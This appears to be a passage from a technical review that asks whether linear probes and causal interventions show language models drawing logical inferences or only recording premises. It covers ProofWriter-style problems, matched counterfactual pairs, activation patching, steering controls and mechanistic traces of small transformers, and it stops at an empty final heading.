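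The predictions in the table are about whether "quiet" and "rich" are true, not about the shape of the tree, which is a less reliable sign of whether the model is reasoning or copying. To find that Anne can't be shown to be rich, a backward-chaining model would look at the rule about rich people, then the rule about quiet people, then her two attributes. Its attention would follow the same links as in the original prompt, even though it reasoned correctly in both cases. So finding the same tree with an attention probe after a fact is negated doesn't by itself show that the model was copying.

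Hou and colleagues ran a similar test: they negated one irrelevant statement in each problem and checked whether LLaMA's answer held up. A test that keeps the graph the same but changes the conclusion would negate a fact that the proof needs, which would leave no correct tree to score against. Researchers would have to train a probe to predict whether each statement follows, or check whether the output of a probe trained on the intact problems changes on the edited ones.

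An earlier study, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021), compared a probe's predictions with a description that had gone out of date. Its texts describe several beakers of colored liquid and then give instructions to pour, drain or mix them, without stating the results. The researchers trained the probe to predict each beaker's final contents from the hidden states of the words that first described it. In the models they studied, BART and T5, these hidden states can also include information from later text.

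With BART, the probe got 75.0% of the beakers fully right. A baseline that assumed nothing had changed since the opening description got 62.7%, and an untrained network got 64.9%, so the probe's advantage over these two was about 10 to 12 points. In a second set of texts, about exploring rooms in a game, the probe was right for 95.2% of objects and pairs of objects, compared with 74.1% for the no-change baseline.

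These results suggest that the probe isn't reading only a copy of the opening description, but it could still be reading a fuller record of the text. The text also contains the instructions, so the probe could have combined them with the starting contents.

### When the probe can draw the conclusion itself

The same problem affects the edits to Anne's prompt. Suppose the model has stored three separate facts about the prompt and derived nothing from them:

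- A is 1 if Anne is kind and 0 if not.
- B is 1 if Anne is young and 0 if not.
- O is 1 if the rule says "or" and 0 if it says "and".

Whether Anne is quiet depends only on the sum A + B + O:

| Attributes Anne has | Sum with "and" | Sum with "or" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, not quiet | 1, not quiet |
| One | 1, not quiet | 2, quiet |
| Both | 2, quiet | 3, quiet |

She is quiet exactly when the sum of the three numbers is at least 2. A linear probe can add the numbers and check whether the total is above 1.5. It will be right in all eight cases, and its output will change correctly with every edit to a fact or to the word "and". It would look as though the model had drawn the conclusion, even though the probe computed it.

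The usual argument for simple probes relies on ProofWriter's rules changing from one prompt to the next. A carefully matched pair of prompts removes this variation, so the relevant facts are always the same and the probe can learn a fixed set of facts to add up.

Researchers can restore some of the variety by changing the names, the attributes and the order of the sentences, and by testing the probe on rules that weren't in its training data, but this may not be enough. If the model has matched each condition of a rule with the fact that satisfies it, its hidden states may contain one signal for "first condition met" and another for "second condition met", whatever the attributes are. A probe could then add up those signals for any rule, even if the model had only matched words and hadn't concluded anything about Anne.

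### A conclusion that a weighted sum can't reach

A linear probe that has only the separate facts cannot compute some conclusions. Suppose the prompt contains two rules: people who are both kind and young are quiet, and people who are neither are also quiet. Anne is then quiet exactly when "Anne is kind" and "Anne is young" are both true or both false.

A linear probe computes a score, pA + qB + r, and answers "quiet" if the score is positive. To get all four cases right, it needs:

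- r > 0, for neither attribute
- p + q + r > 0, for both
- p + r ≤ 0, for kind only
- q + r ≤ 0, for young only

Adding the first two lines gives p + q + 2r > 0. Adding the last two gives p + q + 2r ≤ 0. These can't both be true, so at least one case must be wrong. Getting three out of four right is possible. For example, p = 1, q = 1 and r = −1.5 give the wrong answer only when Anne has neither attribute.

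If the four cases are equally common, the probe can't do better than 75%. If one of them makes up only 10% of the data, the probe can get that case wrong and still score 90%, so the cases need to be balanced. A score well above 75% on balanced data means the hidden states contain something more than A and B stored separately. This is better evidence of inference than any score on "and" or "or".

It still isn't conclusive, because the hidden states may contain the product AB, which is 1 only if Anne is both kind and young. With that product available, a weighted sum is enough:

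A if and only if B = 1 − A − B + 2AB

The formula gives 1 when Anne has both attributes or neither, and 0 when she has just one. A model could store such a product without using it to decide whether Anne is quiet.

There is some evidence that language models store combinations like this. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, discusses the claim that a model that linearly represents two features also linearly represents their XOR, even if it has no obvious use for it. XOR ("one or the other but not both") is true exactly when "if and only if" is false, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. The author expected the claim to be false, but experiments supported it. One explanation in the discussion is that these combinations are a side effect of other useful computation. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially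 with the number of features, so a model is unlikely to compute each one for a purpose.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show how easily this can happen. They study vision models, but their argument applies more generally. With enough varied random features, almost any smooth function of the input is a weighted sum of those features. In one simulation, they passed two numbers through 256 fixed cosine functions and then through a small network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe could recover both numbers almost perfectly, as it could from a trained network.

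Kutluozen and colleagues suggest also running the prediction in reverse, to see how much of the network's activity the two numbers explain. In their widest networks, the two numbers explained 99% of the activity after training with a strong penalty on large weights and 78% after training without it. For the random network, they explained about 20%. Linear probes did equally well on all three. The researchers treat a low percentage as evidence that the two numbers don't dominate the network's activity, but they don't treat a high one as proof that the network is organized around them.

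A proof-tree study would need a control for accidental products. Researchers could run the probe on an untrained network, or have it predict a combination that no rule mentions, such as whether Anne is kind if and only if she is big. If the model stores products indiscriminately, the probe should read this combination as easily as the one that decides whether she is quiet. Researchers could also keep the facts and replace the two rules with a single "and" rule. If the model had computed "kind if and only if young" because the rules required it, that combination should then become harder to read.

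### Problem pairs with opposite answers

Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, come closest to combining matched logic problems with a probe for what logically follows. They trained small transformers to judge whether a statement is provable from a list of facts and rules. The problems use symbols instead of English words, and each symbol has a tag marking it as, for example, a fact, a condition or a conclusion.

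Random problems of this kind contain shortcuts. In one dataset, the number of times the query appeared in a problem had a correlation of 0.431 with whether the query was provable, and the number of rules had a correlation of 0.277. A model or a probe could therefore do fairly well by counting these.

To remove these shortcuts, Vompa and Tammet made a near copy of each problem with the opposite answer. They made an unprovable statement provable by adding a rule that completed a proof and removing another rule with the same conclusion. In their more structured dataset, they usually made a provable statement unprovable by removing one rule that the proof needed and adding a harmless one that also concluded the query. The random problems often had several proofs, so Vompa and Tammet had to remove rules or facts one after another and add replacements. With the copies included, the two correlations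 fell to 0.078 and 0.019.

Their mathematical argument for these pairs also applies to probes. Let d be the size of the difference between two problems in simple features such as counts. To separate their scores by a margin m, a linear classifier on these features needs weights with a total size of at least m/d. Halving d doubles this minimum. Training usually penalizes large weights, so a probe trained on matched pairs is less likely to rely on counting.

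Adding the matched pairs made training much less effective for an eight-layer model that learned only to give answers. It reached 87.9% on new random problems without the pairs and 55.7%, barely better than guessing, with them. Vompa and Tammet suggest that a model that depends on shortcuts has little left to learn from once the shortcuts are gone. A version that also learned to write out proofs, and in which every part of the problem could draw on every other part, reached 98.4% with the pairs, still without writing anything before its answer.

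These pairs aren't strictly same-graph counterfactuals, because swapping rules or facts changes some of the links. Vompa and Tammet also trained the models on the pairs, and they don't report whether the probe gives opposite results on the two members of a pair.

The probe is well suited to the question because it is not trained on the correct labels and therefore cannot learn a useful sum like A + B + O. At each layer, it applies the rotation that best aligns the hidden states with those of the last layer, then uses the model's own final step to choose between "provable" and "unprovable".

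They applied it to every symbol in the problem and compared the results with those of a logic solver. As the number of layers increased from 8 to 128, the intermediate conclusions became more readable on problems up to six steps deep, and accuracy on the structured problems rose from 85.7% to 100%. A record of the premises alone wouldn't mark intermediate statements as provable, so this is fairly good evidence that the larger models derive them. But the models were trained for exactly this task, and the link between readable conclusions and accuracy is a correlation.

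The eight-layer model also shows why a missing intermediate conclusion is hard to interpret. When every rule had one condition, the probe settled on the right answer to six-step problems from about layer 3. When every rule had three conditions, it needed about six layers. Vompa and Tammet's interpretation is that the model merges simple rules, so that "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" become "A leads to C", though they suspect that it mixes several methods. Merged rules can be merged again, so three rounds would be enough for six steps, and the model would never have to mark B as true. If a model did this with Anne's second rule, it could go straight from her two attributes to "rich", and a probe for "quiet" would find nothing even though the model had reasoned correctly.

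### The experiment that is missing

No published study seems to have applied a same-graph counterfactual to a proof-tree probe. Hou and colleagues changed only statements that the proof didn't need. Zhong and colleagues shuffled the labels and removed the facts and rules, but their main experiments never changed which conclusion follows while keeping the links.

A simple version would take problems from ProofWriter's open-world collection and negate one fact that the proof needs. For each derived conclusion, a probe would predict whether it follows in the original problem and in the edited one, and would get credit only if both predictions were right. A probe that always answered "follows" would be right half the time on single problems but would never get a pair right, and guessing would get a quarter of the pairs. A program that traces matching words from "kind" to "quiet" to "rich" would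 also fail, because it would give the same output for both of Anne's prompts. Some of the problems should have "if and only if" conclusions, because on the others the probe might be computing the answer itself rather than reading it from the model.

The test also needs a model that can solve both versions without writing out any steps, and such a model may be hard to find. Vompa and Tammet gave their problems to several open models with around 30 billion parameters. When the models had to answer immediately, their accuracy on the structured problems fell to chance at depths of two or more steps. With written reasoning, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model stayed above 90%.

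Those problems are more abstract than ProofWriter's, so the figures may not apply there. But Zhong and colleagues got their clearest layer-by-layer results from Qwen3-14B before it had written anything. If the model can't answer five-step questions without writing first, the graph in its hidden states is unlikely to be a finished proof. Negating a fact would then leave the probe's output unchanged because the model hadn't yet reached a conclusion.

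## Does the model use what the probe reads?

Even a probe that passed this test would show only that the hidden states contain a conclusion. Finding out whether the model uses that conclusion requires a causal test.

### Ways to intervene

*Ablation* removes a component, such as an attention head, and measures the effect on the model's output. Researchers usually set the component's output to zero or replace it with its average over many inputs. A large drop in accuracy shows that the model depends on the component, but not what the component does.

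In *activation patching*, researchers run the model on two different inputs, save part of the internal state from the first run, and insert it at the same place in the second. If the second run's output moves toward the first's, the inserted state carries information that affects the output.

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, introduced *causal scrubbing* in 2022 to test a full hypothesis about what each part of a model computes. The method replaces many internal states at once with states from randomly chosen inputs, but only where the hypothesis implies that the swap makes no difference. If the model then performs much worse, the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete.

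*Steering* adds a vector to the hidden states while the model runs, often in a direction that a probe has learned. It shows whether adding the vector changes the output, but not whether the model relies on that direction without steering.

### A perfect probe on an unused component

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe a small network in which a perfect probe gives the wrong idea of how the network works. The network takes three numbers from 0 to 9, called i, j and k, and outputs their sum. On the way it computes three values:

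- i + j
- i + j + k
- k

It multiplies these by 0, 1 and 0 and adds the results, so only i + j + k reaches the output. With the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the three values are 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6.

A probe on the component for i + j reads that sum without error, but the output doesn't depend on that component. If we replace the 3 in it with any other number, the output is still 6. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third.

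Activation patching, which Geiger and colleagues call an interchange intervention, reveals the mistake. Suppose one run has the inputs 1, 2 and 3, and another has 4, 5 and 6. If a network adds in two stages, replacing the state for the first sum in the 1, 2, 3 run with the one from the 4, 5, 6 run should change the output to (4 + 5) + 3 = 12. The network above still outputs 6. The prediction must hold for every pair of runs to confirm the two-stage account, so a 9 that came from 3 + 6 must have the same effect as a 9 that came from 4 + 5.

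The method can also give a positive result. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combined words such as "every", "no" and "not", and a tree-shaped logic program supplied the correct labels. BERT got 88.5% right, and interchange interventions showed that some of its internal states played the same role as steps in the program. A network that got only 46% right showed no such match.

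### The same gap in trained models

Geiger's network is artificial, but researchers have found similar gaps in models that nobody designed to have them. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to respond incorrectly to factual statements, using only "True" or "False". They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

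They ranked the features by how closely each one matched the probe's direction, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each one. The two top-100 lists had only 12 features in common. They then ablated three kinds of features and counted how often the model's answer changed:

- Features high on both lists changed 13% of answers when the researchers removed 16 of them, and 27% when they removed 54.
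- Features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%.
- Random features changed about 1%.

Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading the most. The model kept answering "True" or "False" throughout, so the ablations had not simply broken it.

Part of the difference arises because the researchers chose the shared features partly for their effect on the answer. The gap was also smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%, when they chose features on half of the data and tested them on the other half. The result still shows that a probe can rely heavily on a feature that has little effect on the model's answer.

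A model can also use information that a probe cannot decode. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid, which it learned to do perfectly. In one experiment, they ran the model on an image with a square and a rectangle, then copied the square's hidden state into a run on an image with only the square.

Copying the state in the middle layers changed the model's count from 1 to 2, although the second image still contained only the square. Yet probes could not reliably read the count from such states in those layers. In the final layers, probes read the count with more than 90% accuracy, but copying the state no longer changed the model's answer.

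The architecture partly explains the second result. The model takes its count from a separate summary token, and after the last attention step no information can move from the image into that token. Similarly, when a language model answers from the last token of a prompt, the final-layer hidden states of earlier statements can't affect that answer, however well a probe reads them.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* provides a further example. Its prompts set KEY1 to "apple", add filler text, set KEY2 to "banana", add more filler and ask for KEY1. The researchers trained a linear probe on cases where Qwen2.5-3B chose the wrong word. With 256 tokens of filler, the probe identified the right word with an accuracy of 0.739, where chance is about 0.02. Repeating the correct assignment near the question raised the model's own score from 0 to 399 out of 400 with 1,024 tokens of filler.

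The right word appears in the prompt, so the probe recovered a record of the input rather than a conclusion the model had derived. The model answered wrongly even though a correct record was available in its last layer. A probe could therefore recover a correct premise graph from a model that fails to use it.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, warn against concluding from such errors that the information never reached the output. They give an example with two options, 0 and 1, in which the hidden state always holds the correct one:

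| Correct option | Score for option 0 | Score for option 1 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The model always answers 0, so a probe on the hidden state is right every time the model is wrong. But the score for option 1 also reveals the correct answer, so the information reached the scores, but its effect was too small to change the model's answer.

They looked for a real loss of information in Pythia-1.4B, on a task of recalling which words went together. On 193 errors, a decoder that saw only the model's scores for the possible answers was right 18.1% of the time, and one that saw the final hidden state was right 14.0%. These results show no sign that information was lost between the hidden state and the scores. But the test is weak, because guessing among the six words in the prompt would have done about as well as either decoder.

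### Removing heads from GPT-2

Hou and colleagues acknowledge that a model may encode a tree by accident, so they ran a causal test with finetuned GPT-2 on the number task. They reasoned that an attention head involved in finding the k-th smallest number should attend to numbers by size rather than by position in the list.

For each head, they measured the entropy of its average attention over the 16 size ranks, from smallest to largest, and over the 16 positions. Entropy is 0 if a head gives all its attention to, say, the smallest number, and 4 bits if it spreads its attention evenly. They then removed heads in order of entropy, lowest first.

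Removing the 10% of heads most focused on size greatly reduced accuracy, while removing the 40% most focused on position made little difference. When k was 1, the model stayed accurate even without 90% of the position heads. Hou and colleagues conclude that the probing scores are causally related to performance and that models reason by following the tree.

The experiment shows that GPT-2 needs heads that are sensitive to size, and the comparison with position heads makes it unlikely that removing just any heads would have done the same damage. But any method of finding the k-th smallest number has to compare sizes, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-2 first selects the k smallest numbers and then picks the largest of them. To show that, the researchers would have to change which numbers the model had selected and check that its answer changed to match.

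The probe also didn't identify the heads, because it averages attention over all heads and can't single any out. Hou and colleagues didn't run this test on LLaMA with ProofWriter, where the prompt supplies the graph, so their evidence there is only correlational.

### Steering toward the correct graph

Zhong and colleagues tested ProofWriter directly. In their main experiment, the probed hidden states exist only because the researchers appended a statement to the prompt. The model can't be using those states when it answers an ordinary question, because they don't exist then. For steering, the researchers therefore used statements that the model had written itself.

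They let Qwen3-4B write 384 tokens of reasoning and found the places where it mentioned statements from the correct proof. At layer 21, they changed the hidden states at those places so that the three probes would predict depths, distances and links closer to the correct ones. The change was at most 0.1% of the overall size of those hidden states. They then reran the model on the text so far, so that later layers and tokens could respond to the change, and let it continue. In some runs they repeated this after 1,024 and 2,048 tokens.

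They did this with 121 problems that the model had originally answered incorrectly and 121 that it had answered correctly. Each problem had three random continuations, for a total of 363 per group:

| Steering applied after | Correct answers, originally wrong | Correct answers, originally right |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 47 | 332 |
| 384 tokens | 63 | 331 |
| 384 and 1,024 tokens | 71 | 336 |
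| 384, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens | 73 | 334 |

On the problems the model had failed, the share of correct answers rose from 13% to between 17% and 20%. Steering did almost no harm to the answers that were already right. Zhong and colleagues chose the settings on separate problems, so the gain is less likely to come from a lucky combination.

Chance could still account for some of the gain. If we treat the 363 continuations as independent, the increase from 47 to 63 is about 1.7 standard errors and the increase from 47 to 73 is about 2.6. These figures are rough because the three continuations of each problem are related.

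A more serious concern is that steering may give the model part of the solution. The target of the push comes from the annotated proof, so it depends on which statements matter, their order and which one is the final conclusion, even though the push doesn't contain the word "true" or "false". The choice of where to push also reveals part of the solution, because the researchers changed the hidden states only at statements in the correct proof. A model that is failing on a long problem might do better if anything made those statements stand out.

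Steering toward a wrong graph would help settle this. The test would keep the statements and the size of the push the same but shuffle the depths and links. If the wrong graph repaired as many answers as the correct one, the benefit would come from the extra emphasis, not from the graph. If the model uses the graph, a wrong one should also spoil some answers that were originally right. The main text and the appendix on steering compare steering only with no steering, and report neither this control nor a push of equal size in a random direction.

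Results from Ravulapalli and Chadha show why these controls matter. They steered Pythia-1.4B on 271 errors in their word-recall task. Steering toward the correct word, which requires knowing the answer, repaired 241 errors. Steering toward the word that a probe had decoded repaired 174, and a random push of the same size repaired 21.

Zhong and colleagues' method corresponds to steering toward the correct word. They could instead steer toward the graph that their probes predict from the model's own states, without using an answer key. If that also corrected the model's answers, the improvement could not have come from the annotated proof.

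### Reading the premises is not drawing a conclusion

If the correct graph beat all these controls, that would show that the graph affects the model's output, but not that the model performs inference, because even a model that guesses has to read the premises.

A model could answer "true" whenever it can trace matching words from one of Anne's attributes to "rich", while ignoring the word "not" and never checking whether all of a rule's conditions are met. On Anne's original prompt, it would follow kind → quiet → rich and give the right answer. It would fail if researchers ablated the heads that connect the two mentions of "quiet", and if they patched in links from another prompt, its answer would follow those links. It would therefore pass both causal tests without working out whether Anne is quiet. The maze experiments by Spies and colleagues raised the same problem, because their models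 relied on a stored list of connections that the prompt had supplied.

A test of inference has to change a derived conclusion and leave the premises unchanged, as in Geiger's example with the two sums. "Anne is quiet" corresponds to i + j, and "Anne is rich" to the final sum.

Suppose the prompt says that Anne is kind but not young, and the two rules are the usual ones. The correct answer to "Anne is rich" is then Unknown. Researchers find an internal state that seems to stand for whether Anne is quiet and replace it with the corresponding state from a donor prompt in which she is. The answer then depends on what the transplanted state contains:

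| Donor prompt | If the state holds "Anne is quiet" | If it holds only the fact "Anne is young" | If it holds the donor's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anne is kind and young; same rules | True | True | True |
| Anne is big; big people are quiet; quiet people are rich | True | Unknown | True |
| Anne is kind and young; kind and young people are quiet; quiet people are not rich | True | True | False |

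With the first donor, the model would answer True under all three possibilities. In the second, Anne is quiet for a different reason, so a copied fact about her age would not lead the model to answer True. In the third, Anne is quiet but the donor's own answer is False, so a copied answer would make the model answer False. Only a state that holds the derived conclusion makes the model answer True in all three cases.

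The intermediate steps should change too. After the swap, a probe in later layers should read "Anne is rich" as true, while the record of her age should stay the same. This result would be strong evidence that the model had derived an intermediate conclusion and used it.

A failed swap would be harder to interpret. The model might store the conclusion in several places, so that changing one copy has no effect. Or it might never represent "quiet" because it merges the two rules, as Vompa and Tammet suspect their eight-layer model does.

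### Finding the right fact

In *A Implies B*, Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) used patching to trace how three models solve a simple logic problem. A typical prompt contains two rules ("A or B implies C" and "D implies E"), three facts (A is true, B is false and D is true), and a question about the truth value of C. After a few solved examples, the model writes a short proof that starts with the relevant fact, "A is true".

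The researchers studied the moment just before the model writes the first word of the proof. They paired each prompt with one that asks about E, where the proof should start with D. Nothing else in the prompt changed, so the two proofs took different routes through the same premise graph. They then patched the output of individual heads from one run into the other and measured how much this changed the gap between the model's scores for the two possible first words.

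In Gemma-2-9B, which writes a correct proof for about 83% of these problems, they found four groups of heads:

- Rule-locating heads connect the question to the rule that concludes the queried letter. On average, the main one gives more than 85% of its attention to that letter in the rule.
- Rule-moving heads carry this information to the end of the prompt.
- Fact-processing heads attend to the facts that the rule needs. The main one gives about 60% of its attention to the correct fact.
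- Decision heads attend to the letter that the model should write, with about 80% of their attention on that single token.

To test whether these heads were enough, the researchers let 13 of them work normally and gave all the other heads the states from the paired prompt. The 13 heads restored 94% of the normal gap between the scores. The effect disappeared when the researchers left out any one of the four groups. Without the fact-processing heads, for example, the gap was 17% of normal. Without the rule-locating or decision heads, the model strongly favored the answer to the paired prompt.

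They also swapped the order of the rules, and the rule-locating heads had the largest effect. When they swapped the truth values of the facts, the fact-processing heads did. In the larger Gemma-2-27B, they found further heads that attend to "and" and "or" and affect the answer when one word is swapped for the other.

This is much better evidence than a probe alone can give. The model goes from the question to the relevant rule and then to the facts, which is similar to the backward chaining that other researchers have traced in a small transformer. It must also account for truth values, because the proof should cite A and not B.

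But Hong and colleagues measured which fact the model cites. The model writes "C is true" only after it has written "A is true", and the problem has no intermediate conclusion to swap. The experiment shows that the model can find the right part of the premise graph, which it would have to do before it could infer anything.

Timing also matters for proof-tree probes. Hong and colleagues found that the models do little with the rules and facts until they reach the question. In small three-layer transformers trained on the same task, by contrast, part of the answer was already decodable after the second layer. Zhong and colleagues left the question out of their main experiment, but a model may process an appended statement such as "Fiona is green" much as it would a question about Fiona. If so, the graph that the probes recover would partly reflect a search triggered by the appended statement.

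### Problems with an intermediate value

A newer study, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), includes the missing intermediate step. It tests four models from the Qwen3, Llama and Mistral families on problems built from 11 kinds of logical rules. Some problems need one step, while others need two, so that the model has to work out an intermediate value before the final one. The model must answer "True" or "False" without writing anything first.

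One of their prompts states that A is true and B is false, and defines C as "not A or not B", so C is true. The paired prompt changes B to true, which makes C false. The researchers patched hidden states from the original prompt into the run on the paired prompt, one token at a time, and measured how far the answer moved back toward True.

In the early layers, the most important token was the truth value in the stated fact. In the middle layers it was the last token of the definition, and in the late layers it was the last token of the question. Information thus moves through the prompt in stages. The stages kept the same order when the definition came before the facts, so their order doesn't just follow the layout of the prompt.

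The middle stage is the natural place to look for a derived conclusion, but patching a hidden state at the end of the definition would help whether that state held the values of A and B, the value of C or the answer "True". In a one-step problem, the value of C is the answer, so the experiment can't distinguish the two. In the two-step problems, the intermediate value could be swapped on its own, but the main experiments change a stated fact and follow its effects.

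One finding suggests that the models don't rely entirely on intermediate values. In the late layers, the tokens that state the facts still influenced the answer, and more strongly in two-step problems. Among problems of the same length, this influence also tended to be greater for the harder rules, with an average correlation of 0.449. If a model had computed and stored the intermediate value, its answer would depend less on those tokens. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models retain the premises when they can't fully process them in a single pass.

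They also removed groups of attention heads. In Qwen3-14B, removing 64 heads that mark boundaries, move information or retrieve facts lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 53.0%, close to chance. Removing 64 other heads did not weaken the model's preference for the correct answer. But in Mistral-7B, removing other heads also did a lot of damage, so the roles were less distinct. Even in Qwen3, the drop doesn't rule out that the model only guesses from the facts, since such a model would also do worse without the heads that retrieve them.

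All these analyses use pairs in which the model answered both prompts correctly. Qwen3-8B did so for 75.4% of pairs and Mistral-7B for 35.1%. Random guessing would get both right for 25% of pairs, so many of Mistral-7B's successes may have been luck.

### When sub-answers appear

A model that writes out its reasoning before its answer, called chain of thought (CoT), may not need to derive anything while it reads the prompt. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (EACL, a language-processing conference, March 2026), Kudo, Aoki and colleagues tested when intermediate results appear.

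The problems are short chains of arithmetic, such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2, with the question "A = ?". The prompt gives only the equations, so the model has to derive that C is 3, then that B is 5, and then that A is 6. The researchers gave each model three solved examples and trained a separate linear probe for every variable, layer and token position. No sum in the probes' test data appeared in their training data.

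For Qwen2.5-7B on the three-step problems, the best probe for each variable reached these accuracies:

| Variable | Steps needed | While the model reads the problem | While it writes its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 50.6% | 100% |
| B | 2 | 22.6% | 100% |
| A | 3 | 18.1% | 100% |

The values usually became readable a few tokens before the model wrote them. Kudo and colleagues found the same overall pattern in nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. For a variable that the answer didn't need, probe accuracy never exceeded 44%, which suggests that the model didn't fully work out its value.

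Stated and derived values also differed clearly. If the prompt said B = 2, a probe could read that value perfectly before the model wrote anything. This is consistent with a model that records the input as it reads and derives the rest later. Still, the probe for C was right about half the time during the first reading, so some simple calculations may begin early. The solved examples also prompted the model to write out each step, so it had little need to do all the work in advance.

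Kudo and colleagues then patched hidden states from one problem into another. After the model had written its reasoning, patching the states of that reasoning could change the final answer, but patching the states from its first reading of the problem could not. Each written step depended on the one before it, and the answer depended most on the last part of the reasoning.

This comes close to swapping a derived conclusion, because the written reasoning contains sub-answers such as "B = 5" and changing their hidden states changes the final answer. But once the model has written a sub-answer, it can use it as it would a stated fact. The patch therefore shows that the model uses the sub-answer, but not how the model derived it. Showing that would require intervening in the few tokens between when a probe can first read the value and when the model writes it.

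## Must inference leave a visible tree? Evidence from models whose workings were traced

A model might reach the right conclusion without ever forming a proof tree, and a complete graph might be readable before any inference has started. Yet both explanations of the probing results tend to assume that if a model works through a proof, the tree should be visible in its hidden states or attention patterns.

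This is hard to check in LLaMA or Qwen3, because nobody fully knows how they reach their answers. Small transformers trained on a single task are easier to study, and researchers have traced how several of them work. We can therefore compare what a probe would find in these models with what they are doing.

### Finding a path through a tree

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) is the closest match to the proof-tree experiments. It studies a transformer with six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. Each problem is a random tree of 16 nodes, each with at most two children. The prompt lists the tree's links as pairs, parent first, and then names the goal and the root. The goal is always a node without children. The model has to write the path from the root to the goal.

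Each link is like a rule with one condition, the root is like a stated fact, and the goal is like the statement to prove. The list of links corresponds to the premise graph, and the path corresponds to the proof.

The model often has to work out the whole path before it writes anything. If the root has two children, only one leads to the goal, and the model can't tell which without tracing the links in between. After training on 150,000 trees, it was 99.7% accurate on 15,000 new ones, although it had seen only a tiny fraction of all possible trees.

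Brinkmann and colleagues found that the model works backward from the goal:

1. In the first layer, the attention head copies each parent's name onto the token of its child. It also copies the goal to the last token of the prompt.
2. In each later layer, the head looks for the link that ends at the node it found most recently, and copies that link's parent to the last token.

The heads in the later layers are called deduction heads. The first layer only prepares the links, and the model climbs one link in each layer after that, so six layers are enough for five links.

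### Three links, layer by layer

Suppose a tree contains the links 7 → 3, 3 → 12 and 12 → 5, and a side branch 7 → 10. The root is 7 and the goal is 5, so the model should write 3 next, and not 10. Ignoring the rest of the tree, the computation goes like this:

| Stage | Node added to the last token | Are the links decodable? | Path found so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | – | No | None |
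| After layer 1 | 5, the goal | Yes, all of them | None |
| After layer 2 | 12 | Yes | 12 → 5 |
| After layer 3 | 3 | Yes | 3 → 12 → 5 |
| After layer 4 | 7, the root | Yes | 7 → 3 → 12 → 5 |

Brinkmann and colleagues trained linear probes to read each link from the child's token. The probes' F1 score was 0.11 before the first layer and 1.00 after it. On the parent's token, it rose only from 0.13 to 0.19, because the parent comes before the child and its representation can't include information from later tokens. They report these scores only for the first layer, but later heads look up the same links, so the information must still be present after that layer.

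After one layer, a simple probe can recover the entire premise graph without error, but the model has not yet joined any two links. The path doesn't exist until three layers later. The probe reads only a copy of the prompt, which the first head learned to organize during training.

If the goal were 10, the path would be a single link, but the hidden states of the links would be the same because the goal comes after them in the prompt. A probe on the link tokens would therefore return the same graph for every question, while the nodes that the model adds to the last token would change.

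### Testing the traced account

Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing to test their account of what each head does. They propose that the head in layer 3 adds the node two links above the goal, and that nothing else about its output matters. So they replaced its output with its output on another tree that had the same node two links above the goal. In the example, a tree with the links 3 → 9 and 9 → 14 and the goal 14 would work, because node 3 is again two links above the goal.

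The model kept close to 100% of its performance for paths of up to five links, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing. This is similar to a test with donor prompts, because the donor tree can reach the same intermediate result through different links.

A head that had no effect on the answer would also pass this test, so scrubbing isn't enough by itself. In the first two layers, the researchers could confirm the copying and the lookup directly from the weights. The MLPs made this analysis too complicated in later layers, so the evidence there consists of scrubbing and attention patterns that show each head moving one link up.

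### Paths with more links than the model has layers

Some paths in these trees have far more than five links. The model handles many of them by working on several parts of the tree at once. It uses tokens that it doesn't otherwise need, such as commas, as working memory. Brinkmann and colleagues call them register tokens. Each one climbs from some node, and in the final layers, the last token picks up any partial path that overlaps with its own. If the last token holds B → C → G and a register token holds A → E → B, the model can join them and move up two more links.

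Most of this work takes place before the goal appears in the prompt. The starting nodes depend largely on position. For example, the token at position 36 usually starts from node 6. A linear probe recovered the partial paths from the register tokens after layer 4 with an F1 of about 0.93. The researchers took the probe's labels from the paths that the attention patterns implied each token should hold, not from the correct answers, and then checked that the hidden states matched.

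They also replaced the register tokens' hidden states with those from other trees. This had no effect on paths of up to four links, very little effect on paths of five, and a large effect on longer ones.

Joining two links is inference, because the resulting connection is not in the prompt. But many of the partial paths are irrelevant to the question. If researchers scored a probe against the correct path, they would count these partial paths as mistakes, even though the model had derived them correctly.

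The model also has a fallback for hard problems. The heads in the last two layers raise the score of any child of the current node that has children of its own, which helps the model avoid dead ends without finding the full path. A probe for the current node's children had an F1 of 0 after layer 4, 0.48 after layer 5 and 0.98 after layer 6.

That result weakens the argument from the order in which parts of a proof became decodable in LLaMA and Qwen3, because a property that appears late hasn't necessarily taken more steps to infer. In the traced model, the prompt states which children a node has, yet this information reaches the last token later than nodes several links above the goal do.

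### The same tree in a different order

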